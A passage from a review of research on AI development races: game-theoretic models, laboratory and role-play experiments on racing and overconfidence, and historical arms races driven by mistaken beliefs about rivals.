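*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that developers can race more when they know where their rivals stand. In its model, each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e stands for enmity, and at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

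Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster when two teams compete, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody's known | Own known | Everyone's known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
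| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing is cautious because cutting safety would slightly hurt its prospects. It starts with an even chance of winning. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise that chance to about 55%, but a tenth of those wins would be disasters, so its chance of winning without a disaster would fall slightly below 50%.

In the model in the first row, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, so only weak teams take large risks. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 1.5, the risk of disaster is 10% when each team knows only its own capability and 70% when each knows both. If they are 1.2 and 0.1, the risk is 40% when each knows only its own and zero when each knows both, because the stronger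 team can see that the other is no threat. Making capabilities public therefore reduces the risk when one team is far ahead but increases it when the race is close. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they look more like the first pair.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when no team's capability is known or when every team's is. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because the best of many teams is seldom weak. For example, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that more competition increases the danger, but the firms in their model don't differ in hidden ability, so the two results are compatible.

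Much of this depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but replace teams with states and add luck. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. On their scale, a state with a lead of 0.3 wins 65% of the time if m is 2, 86% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more.

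When enmity is high and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, making capabilities public raises the risk if m, the degree to which a lead rather than luck decides the race, is above about 6, and lowers it if m is below that. Two states that know they are level have the most to gain from cutting corners when a tiny lead decides the race, but they quickly become more careful as luck matters more. A state that knows only its own weakness changes its behavior less as luck matters more, so the risk becomes higher when capabilities are private. The earlier warning about information is therefore a special case in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, and it fits a race near its end better than one in its early stages.

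Whether a wide gap makes a race safer also depends on how much the laggard stands to lose. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report from related work that a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high, presumably because a desperate laggard has little to gain from caution. They also find that the race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness, and not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Caution then still slows down the side that takes it, but that side gets less of the benefit.

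They illustrate the theory with historical races. For instance, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals, who didn't know how far behind they were, didn't start a race. Such cases make the mechanism believable but hardly test it, because nobody measured m, which they admit is difficult to quantify.

Players in these two models may lack information, but they have no false beliefs about how capability is distributed or how much a lead is worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption that players know the value of a lead, m, and false beliefs could do most damage here. A developer that overestimates m will cut corners for a lead that is worth little. A developer that estimates m correctly might still cut corners if it thinks its rival overestimates m. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could have this effect. They gave excitement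 about language models as an example, though that example looks weaker now than it did in 2023.

### Doubting that a rival will stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why firms might keep racing when they would all rather stop.

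In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Unlike the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they can't slow down or start again. A disaster can strike while either firm is advancing, and it ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, they are safe and keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profit from continuing because it keeps expecting to pull ahead. When the danger is too great even for that firm, a well-informed one can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. In some of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, well-informed firms go all the way to this point, so an outsider couldn't tell them from mistaken ones by where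 they stopped.

The ceiling can disappear if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and is still exposed to the danger in the meantime. If noticing takes long enough, one possible equilibrium is that both firms race until disaster strikes. In one numerical example, racing forever is worth about 1.2 to each firm per unit of current profit and stopping together is worth 10, yet racing forever is still an equilibrium if a stop takes more than 15 units of time to notice on average. When firms notice sooner, both eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot the ceiling. The faster they notice, the smaller the overshoot.

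Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. The rival needn't be crazy in the ordinary sense. Developer A, with its 5% estimate, would look much the same from outside if its rivals couldn't react in time. In the example, with an average delay of 2, there are three possibilities:

- If each firm thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
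- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what they expect.
- Above 17%, a firm would rather stop first than race forever. If the figure is 50% and both firms are in fact rational, they race forever at most about 4% of the time.

A firm needs little trust in its rival to stop first in this example, mainly because the danger is so great that disaster comes after one unit of time on average. If the hazard is cut from 1 to 0.55, the same formulas imply that a firm will stop first only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to be rational. The two pessimists in the earlier game also tolerated less suspicion when the danger was smaller. Distrust may therefore do most harm when the danger is serious enough to make stopping worthwhile but not overwhelming.

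Two rational firms that distrust each other can race to a disaster that neither wanted. Each wrongly suspects that the other will never stop, but the mistake may be reasonable, because a rational firm that hasn't stopped yet looks the same as one that never will.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help two firms stop together. Suppose each thinks the other is about 8% likely to be rational. If news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time on average, they can still stop together, because each loses a lot by waiting to see whether the other has really stopped. As news gets faster, they lose less by waiting, so both wait and neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.6. Between those two delays, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than no improvement,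 but only for firms that trust each other very little.

Fatalism can also prolong the race. If the danger persists after both firms have stopped, stopping only prevents it from growing. With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rising by 0.05 per unit of time, a firm whose profits grow by 20% per unit stops if the existing hazard is 0.1 but continues if it is 0.4, because it then has less future to protect. A developer that overestimated the danger, believing catastrophe was already likely whatever it did, would race for the same reason.

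### Why information helps in one model and harms in another

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side can learn how strong its rivals are. Each side chooses its safety level only once, so it can use this information to compete but not to reward a rival's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped and can respond by stopping too. Information about a rival's strength is therefore most dangerous when a small lead is enough to win and neither side can respond to the other's restraint. News that a rival has held back is most useful when it arrives quickly and the firms have some trust in each other.

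None of these models lets developers learn how dangerous the technology is. In the game between A and B, evidence that the risk is 15% would raise A's estimate above the threshold and make mutual restraint possible. But accurate evidence can also leave both developers worse off. If the true risk is 5% and both believe it is 20%, they can hold back and each get a payoff of 0. If they learn the truth, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and each has an expected payoff of −0.45. Better safety research might therefore need an enforceable agreement alongside it.

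An outside evaluator could in principle report that a company has paused, or that its model is dangerous, without saying how far ahead the company is. This would be hard, because a test that finds a dangerous ability also reveals that the company has built a model with it.

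## Experiments and role-play games with human players

In a laboratory race, the experimenter sets the prize and the danger, and so can work out afterwards which choices were mistakes. This can't be done for a real AI company, because nobody knows the true prize or danger it faces. The drawback is that the players are mostly students and online workers competing for small sums.

### A race between two imaginary companies

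Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had them act as two companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If they tied, each got 50.

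Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. When both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and when both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. When they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But each Unsafe choice added to the risk of a setback, in which the winner would lose everything earned in the race. The risk was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, so a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who tied each faced their own risk, but a player who lost the race faced none. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes the average race nine rounds long.

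Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who were 28 years old on average. About 44% of them were South African.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that participants would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 90% and 60% groups. The rate was only modestly higher, at 64%, when the maximum risk was much lower, at 10%, in a group the researchers added after seeing the first results.

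The other findings need more caution because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed, and enough comparisons will eventually turn up a pattern by chance. The clearest pattern is that players followed each other. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.61), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The effect was weaker, at about 1.3 times (p = 0.057), in the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. People also copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, so this behaviour may have little to do with racing in particular.

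The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead chose it slightly more often. This reversal could be misleading because bold players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effects of being ahead and being bold. Participants who opened with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later, which could be due to momentum, as the researchers suggest, or to boldness.

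### When Unsafe was a mistake

The table shows what a player can expect to earn, under the experiment's payoffs, if each player sticks to one choice for an entire race of average length. It also shows how often participants chose Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
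| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two players who both choose it earn slightly more than two careful players. Judged by earnings, the careful participants were the ones who made mistakes.

At 60%, the game is a stag hunt, and a player should choose Unsafe if the rival is more than about 32% likely to choose it throughout. Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, so it was fairly reasonable for players to suspect their rivals.

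At 90%, the same calculation gives 97%, so a player would have to be almost certain that the rival was reckless to justify choosing Unsafe. Two players who raced all the way could expect about 7 points each instead of 59, a loss of about £1. Yet participants chose Unsafe as often as at 60%. This is the experiment's best evidence of error, because players who understood the payoffs should have chosen Unsafe less often at 90% unless they were nearly sure their rivals would race.

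However, participants could also mix the two choices, and some mixtures were clever. In a nine-round race at 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe eight times has only a 10% chance of a setback. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. This strategy stops working if the rival also chooses Unsafe once in response.

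Being behind could also be an advantage. If one player always chooses Unsafe and the other chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe after that, the second player finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 points with no risk of a setback. When the risk of a setback is 90%, the winner can expect only about 12. Fernández Domingos and Han describe Unsafe choices by lagging players as consistent with a fear of falling behind, but some of those players may have been collecting the higher payoff without risk. Distinguishing between these motives would require knowing what the players expected their rivals to do. The researchers asked about this in a closing questionnaire but didn't use the answers in their analysis.

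The researchers built a model of how strategies might spread if people copied others who earned more. It reproduces the broad differences between the three groups, but it fits best when people are assumed to be almost indifferent to earnings. At the fitted sensitivity to earnings, someone comparing two strategies would switch to one worth 50 points more only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The model therefore fits a population that is often too careful when the danger is small and too reckless when it is large.

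The experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group who made the same choices alone. The danger also differed from the one in most models of AI races. A setback never hurt the other player, so participants could protect themselves completely by holding back. A developer that holds back may still suffer from a rival's disaster, so real developers could have less reason to be careful than these participants did.

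### Leaders, followers and gamblers

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known model of patent races in the laboratory. In the model, by the economists Harris and Vickers, competitors invest in several stages of research and the first to finish wins. The leader should invest more than the follower, and the race should become more like a monopoly as the gap widens. But in the experiment, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and wider gaps did not push the race towards a monopoly. Players who were level did invest more near the end, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as the race went on.

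This makes it harder to predict what companies will do using equilibrium models. If laggards keep trying after a well-informed player would have given up, a large lead may calm a race less than it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the players chose how much to invest, not how much safety to sacrifice, so the result applies only partly to AI races.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, which varied whether players started level, ahead or behind in races with no fixed end. Players tried hardest when they were level. This agrees better with the theory that close races are the most intense, and it suggests that the small gaps between today's American AI companies encourage effort. Like Zizzo's, though, the experiment measured investment in research, so it can't show whether a close race also makes players careless.

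In other experiments, people compete for a prize by choosing how much risk to take. In their review of this work, which includes a 2014 experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy, Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants often take more risk when it improves their relative performance, when they are unlikely to win, and when the winner takes more of the prize. Taking more risk in these situations is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a player is 10 points behind with one move left, only the winner gets paid, and the leader will make a safe move that adds 5 points. If the player who is behind also plays safe, they are certain to lose. A gamble that adds 20 points with a probability of 30% and otherwise subtracts 20 loses 8 points on average, but it is the better choice because it gives them a 30% chance of the prize.

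Such a gamble is a mistake if the player has misjudged the odds or can be paid without coming first, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been so far.

### Betting on one's own skill

The best-known experiment on overconfidence in competition is Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). They wanted to know whether so many new businesses fail because founders overrate themselves. Founders might instead enter a market briefly and profitably, or knowingly accept a high chance of failure for a small chance of a large payoff. Data on real businesses can't easily separate these explanations, so Camerer and Lovallo built a small market in a laboratory.

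Each player started a round with $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants. Players who stayed out kept their $10. Those who entered were ranked, and those who ranked high enough to fit in the market shared $50, with higher ranks getting more. The other entrants lost their $10. In half the rounds the ranks were random, and in the other half they depended on how well each player did on a test of puzzles or trivia. The same people played both kinds of round, so a taste for gambling should have affected both. Nobody learned their ranks until the end.

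Suppose there is room for four firms, which share $50, and every other entrant loses $10. If nine players enter, the gains and losses cancel out. With more than nine, entrants lose money on average. The players also had to forecast how many would enter. Someone who forecasts eleven entrants and enters anyway expects the average entrant to lose money, so underestimating the number of entrants can't explain the choice. That player either enjoys the risk or expects to be better than average.

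Camerer and Lovallo found that more players entered when skill decided the ranks, and the players' forecasts suggested that they were overconfident rather than underestimating the number of competitors. Entry was highest in sessions where people had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They apparently forgot that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason, a mistake called reference group neglect. AI developers may make a similar mistake if each feels exceptionally able to build AI safely while competing against others who entered the field feeling the same way.

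The result hasn't replicated well. Six of the original eight sessions contained only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that betting on skill drew in more players. Volunteering for a test of skill led to less entry, the opposite of the original finding. The women who had volunteered scored worse than the men on a quiz about sports and current events, and rationally entered less often. Their second experiment, which ranked players by how well they added numbers, showed no sign of overconfident entry and no difference between men and women.

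The replication wasn't exact. For example, it used mazes instead of puzzles in the first two sessions, and it took place in another country many years later. The original players were also arguably a better match for the heads of the leading AI companies, who are nearly all men and chose an extremely competitive business. But an effect that disappears when women take part or the test changes is a weak basis for claims about a whole industry.

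A rival explanation for the original result is that people may like betting on subjects they know about, even if they don't think they are better than others. Someone who enters a chess tournament for fun hasn't necessarily misjudged his chances.

In later market-entry experiments, people crowded into contests over easy tasks and avoided contests over hard ones. When a task is hard, people tend to overestimate how well they will do, but to overestimate others even more. Building AGI safely is surely hard. If developers behaved like these players, they would overrate their rivals as well as their own ability to control the technology. They would then race because they feared losing and underestimated the danger of what they were building, which is a different reason from the one Camerer and Lovallo studied. This conjecture about developers is based on students doing quizzes, and nobody seems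 to have tested it on AI developers.

### Acting out a race to AGI

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-play game for groups, includes the governments, spies, treaties and crises that laboratory games leave out. Two teams usually play the United States and China, and two others play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. The teams choose up to two political actions, which can be almost anything, and divide their researchers among projects on a map of future AI technologies. They can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

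*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. In the other 38, the players came from existing groups, mostly think tanks, university courses, training programmes and student societies. Four of these groups came from AI companies. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training to do so.

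The companies nearly always raced when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own projects until the end. Several teams often finished the most advanced AI on the same final turn. In quite a few games, the side about to lose attacked the leader to stop it. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it frequently caught players unprepared late in the game. Leaving their systems open to theft looks like a miscalculation, because the players knew that others could act in secret.

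Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one team with substantial AI research broke it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team accepted, even though many of the players knew about the danger and had discussed it during the game. Players sometimes paused before reaching that level, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that those pauses often prevented a catastrophe. Restraint may therefore be easier while the most advanced AI is still out of reach, which agrees with the model by Abraham and colleagues in which cooperation weakens as AGI gets close.

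The game encourages teams to race, so it is limited evidence that well-informed people would race to the end in reality. Its designers gave each team conditions for victory and wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. After a treaty, the facilitator could privately ask every team whether it wanted to comply or cheat, which probably leads some players to consider cheating. A team that breaks a treaty on the last turn also has little reason to wait, because the game ends before it faces the consequences. Real companies expect to keep operating after they deploy a model.

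The records are also poor. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper with a colleague who organised their recollections. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. Their impressions aren't independent, because they compared notes between games. They also give few counts of how often anything happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit most of these weaknesses.

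The game is probably most useful for finding possibilities that a simple model overlooks. For instance, none of the models covered so far lets a player who is about to lose attack the winner. But we can't infer how likely such events are from how often they occur in the game, and the portrayals may partly reflect what the players already believed. The players were mostly Westerners, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that they generally portrayed China as more consistent and responsible than the United States. That may be true of China, but how British students play the Politburo is weak evidence for it.

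### Executives and their stand-ins

An online participant in these games could lose only about £1 by racing at the 90% risk level, which is little reason to think hard about the rules. An executive has staff to do the calculations and billions of dollars at stake, so the near indifference to payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han found should be smaller among executives. It may not disappear, because executives, unlike the players, aren't shown the exact probability of disaster.

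Overconfidence might be worse among executives. People who doubt themselves seldom start AI companies, and those who started successful ones have had years of evidence that their bets pay off. But it could be milder if experience teaches people their limits. Danková and Servátka cite some studies in which experts were more overconfident than novices and others in which overconfidence declined with experience. Experience is likely to help only if people find out when they were wrong. The players in the market game made 24 decisions before learning how they ranked, and an AI developer could release several models without learning how close any of them had come to causing a disaster.

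The finding that players copy a rival's last move probably transfers best to AI developers, because it appears in many repeated games and doesn't depend on unusual payoffs. But participants saw exactly what their rival had done after every round. Executives mostly see product launches, announcements and rumours, so they could respond to a careless move that their rival never made. None of these experiments tested that possibility, although it would be easy to test by sometimes showing players a false report of the other side's choice.

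A player can also choose Unsafe on a whim, whereas a chief executive may have to persuade a board, investors and a safety team, any of whom could prevent a mistake or push for one. Groups from AI companies played four of the games, which might have shown whether people who work at these companies behave differently, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report those games separately.

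## Past races that rested on wrong beliefs, and some that did not

Governments and companies have run races with far more at stake than laboratory races, and archives opened decades later often show what each side was really doing. *Are you really in a race?* (Haydn Belfield, 2022) uses two American examples to warn people who work on AI. In the 1940s and again in the late 1950s, some of the cleverest people in the country helped it sprint towards a terrible weapon because they believed a totalitarian enemy was sprinting too. Belfield uses "sprint" to mean something like the atomic bomb project, which took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. He argues that the enemy had decided against sprinting both times, so the American effort mainly brought the weapon forward. The declassified record supports the core of this argument but not all of the details.

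### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and Szilárd feared that Hitler would have such a bomb before anyone else. The letter asked mainly for faster research and a secure supply of uranium, though Belfield describes it as a call for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Belfield notes in the comments that the United States did little until 1941, when an Australian physicist came to press the case and Britain offered to share its research. Roosevelt approved the programme that October.

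According to Belfield, Germany decided against a programme comparable to the Manhattan Project in June 1942. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and to divert workers and materials from other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear reaction wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The historian Mark Walker puts the turning point a few months earlier, when the German army lost interest. Both dates came before the Americans produced their first chain reaction in December 1942, so the Manhattan Project had no serious German rival for nearly all of its duration.

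The fear of a German bomb was a reasonable error at first, but not by late 1944, when Allied investigators were finding German papers that showed how little had been done. That autumn Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, heard from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. Officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. No other scientist left for this reason, although one of Belfield's readers points out that the information was available to everyone at Los Alamos. Staying wasn't necessarily a mistake, since most of the money had been spent and the bomb might end the war with Japan. But many of the scientists had joined to deter Germany, and few seem to have asked themselves whether they accepted the new purpose.

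Belfield thinks the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen American secrets. Belfield suggests that countries might have agreed on international control if the weapon had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. This is mostly guesswork, because British scientists had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and nobody knows how long governments would have waited to pursue one in peacetime.

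### The bomber gap

At a 1955 air show, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stand several times in different formations. Western observers thought they saw at least 20, which implied a fleet of up to 40 because some aircraft are always out of service. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces two years of overestimates to this display. Air Force experts forecast 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1961, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, and the US government sped up production of its B-52 bomber.

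Better analysis, helped by photographs from the U-2 spy plane, had brought the estimates close to reality by 1958. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and put its effort into missiles. In their March 1956 estimate, which the CIA reprints, American analysts had warned that Moscow might prefer to concentrate on missiles, but they based their forecast on the judgment that Soviet leaders would need many bombers.

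### The missile gap

The same kind of mistake began again almost immediately. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The CIA then expected 100 Soviet missiles by 1960 and the Air Force expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reports that the US defence secretary told senators the Soviet Union might soon lead by three to one, but denied that this would leave America undefended. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

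*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the forecasts the intelligence agencies agreed on in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Majority forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
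| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

In 1961 the United States had about 40 such missiles, ten times as many as the Soviet Union. An American estimate in June of that year gave a range of 50 to 100 Soviet missiles, and the next one, in September, cut it to between 10 and 25. Belfield follows Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, in saying that the June estimate revealed exactly four. That figure comes from later analysis, so the people making decisions in 1961 never had the sudden, clear correction that Belfield describes.

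They did have considerable earlier evidence. In late 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by the following July. By August 1959 it had seen only 15 and concluded that there was no crash programme, though it still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. By April 1960 another group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, reckoned that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, but there was no sign of them.

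The Air Force replied that the search had missed the missiles. This was reasonable in early 1960, because U-2 flights had covered only part of the country, and they ended in May when the Soviets shot one down. The argument became much weaker once satellites were photographing the rest. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where missiles were likely to be, and a typical site had eight launchers. The Air Force still believed there were about 50 working launchers, enough for about six sites. If each site had an even chance of being seen, the chance of missing all six was 1 in 64. The State Department's text of the agencies' estimate, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), includes the Air Force's reasons for dissenting. One was that aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a large missile force, but Khrushchev was bluffing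 about having one.

Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". That judgment seems right for 1957 and 1958, when Soviet secrecy left analysts with little evidence beyond the tests. It is generous for 1960, when the same agencies had just been wrong about bombers and a long search had found almost nothing. The book also notes that the highest figures came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large threat. The Army and Navy guessed correctly in June 1961 that the Soviets had only "a few" missiles. But they were competing with the Air Force for money, so they may have been right partly because a small threat suited them.

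Belfield says officials sidelined these dissenters, which describes the public debate better than the secret one. The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, so anyone cleared to read it could see how little the agencies agreed.

His claim that the Soviets decided against a missile build-up in 1958 also needs qualifying. The September 1961 estimate inferred that they had decided to deploy only a few of their first missile, which was huge and awkward to fuel, while urgently developing a better one. By mid-1964 they had between 205 and 235 launchers, according to a later estimate published by the State Department. So the Soviets were racing, but later than the Americans had feared. Some of their build-up may have been a response to the American one, so it is hard to use as proof that the original fear was sound.

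After the Soviet successes of 1957, the mistaken belief in a missile gap led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen programmes for nuclear attack. Belfield thinks this brought intercontinental missiles forward by around five years. That looks too long for the first missiles. The American Atlas became operational in September 1959, less than two years after Sputnik, so it must have been well advanced before anyone worried about a gap. The effect on the number of missiles was probably larger. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning. He defended the decision as sound given the information available, but Belfield notes that the build-up didn't slow when the information improved.

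Khrushchev also made a mistake by boasting about his missiles. Like the Russian warnings of 1914, his boasts were useful to him whether or not they were true, but this time the Americans believed them and built far more missiles than he had. Belfield suggests that the Soviets tested the largest bomb ever exploded in response to a speech on 21 October 1961, in which an American official exposed the bluff. The test took place nine days later, but Khrushchev had announced it before the speech.

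### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. Belfield says that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. The Soviet Union therefore broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

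This belief was harder to correct than the belief in a missile gap. A missile site is enormous, but germ weapons can be made in a building that looks like a vaccine factory, and the treaty provided for no inspections. Still, the Americans had scrapped their weapons before any treaty required it, which should have counted as some evidence against the belief.

Fear is also only part of the explanation. The Soviet programme dated back to the 1920s, and Belfield himself describes a large military and industrial lobby that wanted it to grow. People who want to break a treaty have a reason to believe that the other side is breaking it. We would need evidence from inside the Soviet leadership to tell which officials were afraid and which found the fear useful. It is similarly hard to tell whether AI companies that cite their rivals are afraid of them or find the fear useful.

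### Races against a real rival

Americans have also underestimated a rival. Belfield mentions an estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take 20 years, while the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had come much closer by suggesting three or four. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The Soviets tested a bomb that August. Officials who expected the American monopoly to last had less reason to bargain over it, so this error, like the opposite one of imagining a race, may have made the world more dangerous.

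The surprise led directly to the race for the hydrogen bomb. Several leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, opposed building it, but Truman overruled them in January 1950. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955. Soviet scientists had started work before Truman decided, so he was right that he had a rival. American restraint might not have stopped them. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness, though Sakharov had no part in Stalin's decisions and was guessing. If he was right, this race looks like a prisoner's dilemma, and better intelligence would not have prevented it.

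Belfield's other counterexample is the race between Britain and Germany to build dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships that made older ones obsolete after 1906. He says that "perhaps" the intelligence was correct. The British were right about what Germany wanted, since German law set out the building programme in public, but they overestimated its speed. In March 1909 the British navy minister told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, when it actually had nine. The scare pushed the government into ordering eight ships in a year when ministers had been arguing over four or six. Even in a real race, one side can exaggerate how fast the other is moving and spend far more than it needs to.

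### Two races between companies

Companies usually know more about their competitors than Cold War governments knew about theirs, because competing companies sell to the same customers. Their worst mistakes in a race may therefore be about something other than their competitors.

In 2010 Airbus announced a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. The next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft but decided instead to put new engines on its old 737, which was quicker. The threat was real, and nothing was obviously wrong with the response at that point.

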